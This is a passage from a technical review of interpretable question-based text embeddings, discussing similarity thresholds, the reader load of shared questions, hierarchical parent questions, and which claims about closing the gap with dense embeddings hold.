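Oda and colleagues find that scores peak at a threshold of about 0.3. Above that, scores gradually fall while the load on the reader keeps dropping, so a user can trade some accuracy for a shorter explanation. Sun and colleagues suggest a high threshold for quick decisions and a low one for careful analysis. Thresholds below 0.3 are worse on both measures, because they give the reader more questions and lower the score.

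### Replacing specific questions with broader ones

Oda and colleagues' hierarchy lowers the load without changing the score. The system still computes the similarity from the specific answers, but the reader sees only the broader *parent* questions linked to the shared ones, each listed once:

reduced load = number of different parents among the shared questions.

In their example of a blood-pressure query and a matching passage, the shared questions include "Is there a clear intent to explain a concept or process?" and "Is the information provided related to health or medical conditions?". Four shared questions become two broader ones: whether the article is concerned with enhancing understanding or skills, and whether it discusses physical or anatomical concepts.

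Oda and colleagues plot the loads but don't list them. Without the replacement, their fourth level has about the same load as CQG-MBQA. The replacement reduces the load, most of all at the deeper levels and at low thresholds. They consider the third level the best compromise because the load rises sharply from the third to the fourth.

Part of this improvement comes from how the questions are counted. The reader no longer sees the answers that produced the score. If 30 of 40 shared questions have a parent about health and the other 10 have one about research, the reader sees two questions and can't tell that health contributes three times as much. Printing the counts next to the parents would fix this. A parent can also be misleading, because the specific question doesn't always imply it. We could even replace every shared question with "Is this a text?" and get a load of 1 at full accuracy.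 A low load is therefore useful only if the broader questions still explain the result, which we can't determine by counting them.

### Whether a long list of readable questions is readable

How long a question set can reasonably be depends on why people are reading it. One person could check all 9,614 questions of CQG-MBQA for bad wording or accidental cues in about 13 hours, at five seconds each, which is tedious but only has to be done once. Following a single comparison with 449 shared questions is less practical, because the reader has to repeat the work for every pair.

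With cosine similarity, picking out the most important questions doesn't shorten the explanation, because every shared question contributes equally to the score. A reader who looks at ten of 449 has seen about 2 per cent of what makes the texts similar. Learned weights could help by concentrating the prediction on a few questions, but ridge regression tends to spread the weight over overlapping questions.

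Limits are much stricter in fields that rely on people following a model's reasoning. *Predictability and stability testing to assess clinical decision instrument performance for children*, a study of rules for doctors treating children with torso injuries, allows fewer than ten logical steps so that doctors can apply the rules in real time. The 29 questions that Benara and colleagues selected for one listener come much closer to this limit than any of the general-purpose sets do.

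No user study appears to have tested whether people understand comparisons or predictions better with a question set. Sun and colleagues illustrate their method with nine questions about two studies of cocoa and chocolate, which doesn't show what it is like to read hundreds. Oda and colleagues inspected only a sample of their questions and say that a more comprehensive human evaluation is needed. Evidence from other models gives some reason for caution. According to *Investigating the Duality*, a study of policy decisions found no direct trade-off between accuracy and explainability, but interpretable models were not inherently easier to explain.

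*Disciplining Deliberation* notes that people rarely want interpretability for its own sake, so a useful study would measure what people can do with the answers. For example, all participants could see two texts and their similarity score. One group would also see a list of all the specific questions the texts share, another would see the broader parent questions, and a third would see no questions. Some of the lists would include deliberately wrong answers. If the first two groups didn't notice bad scores more often than the third, the questions would not have helped, even if each one was readable.

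### Which versions of the claim hold

Whether "the gap closes as question sets grow" depends on what one means by it:

| Version of the claim | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Some finite list of questions misses nothing | True for texts of limited length | Questions about every character |
| Longer lists score higher | Supported, with shrinking gains | Similarity scores of 66.9, 74.3, 78.8 and 79.3 over Oda and colleagues' four levels |
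| More questions of the same kind close the gap on general text tasks | Refuted for lists of up to about 16,000 questions | With 16,419 questions, retrieval scores 31 and the embedding 56 |
| A short list can match an embedding when training data are few | Supported by one brain study | The lead may come from having fewer inputs |
| New kinds of questions, accurate answers and learned weights together close the gap | Untested | No study combines all three |
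| The gap closes while people can still follow the answers | Untested | Load measurements, but no user studies |

The last two versions may be easier to satisfy together than the 449 shared questions suggest. The load depends on how many questions get a "yes" for both texts, and a very long list can keep this number low if most of its questions rarely get a "yes", as with questions about single words. A vocabulary has tens of thousands of words, but a ten-word search query can share at most ten of them with any document. Since word matching already beats CQG-MBQA on retrieval, adding word questions to a few hundred broad ones could both narrow the retrieval gap and shorten the explanation, though it would help much less on tasks such as ArguAna.
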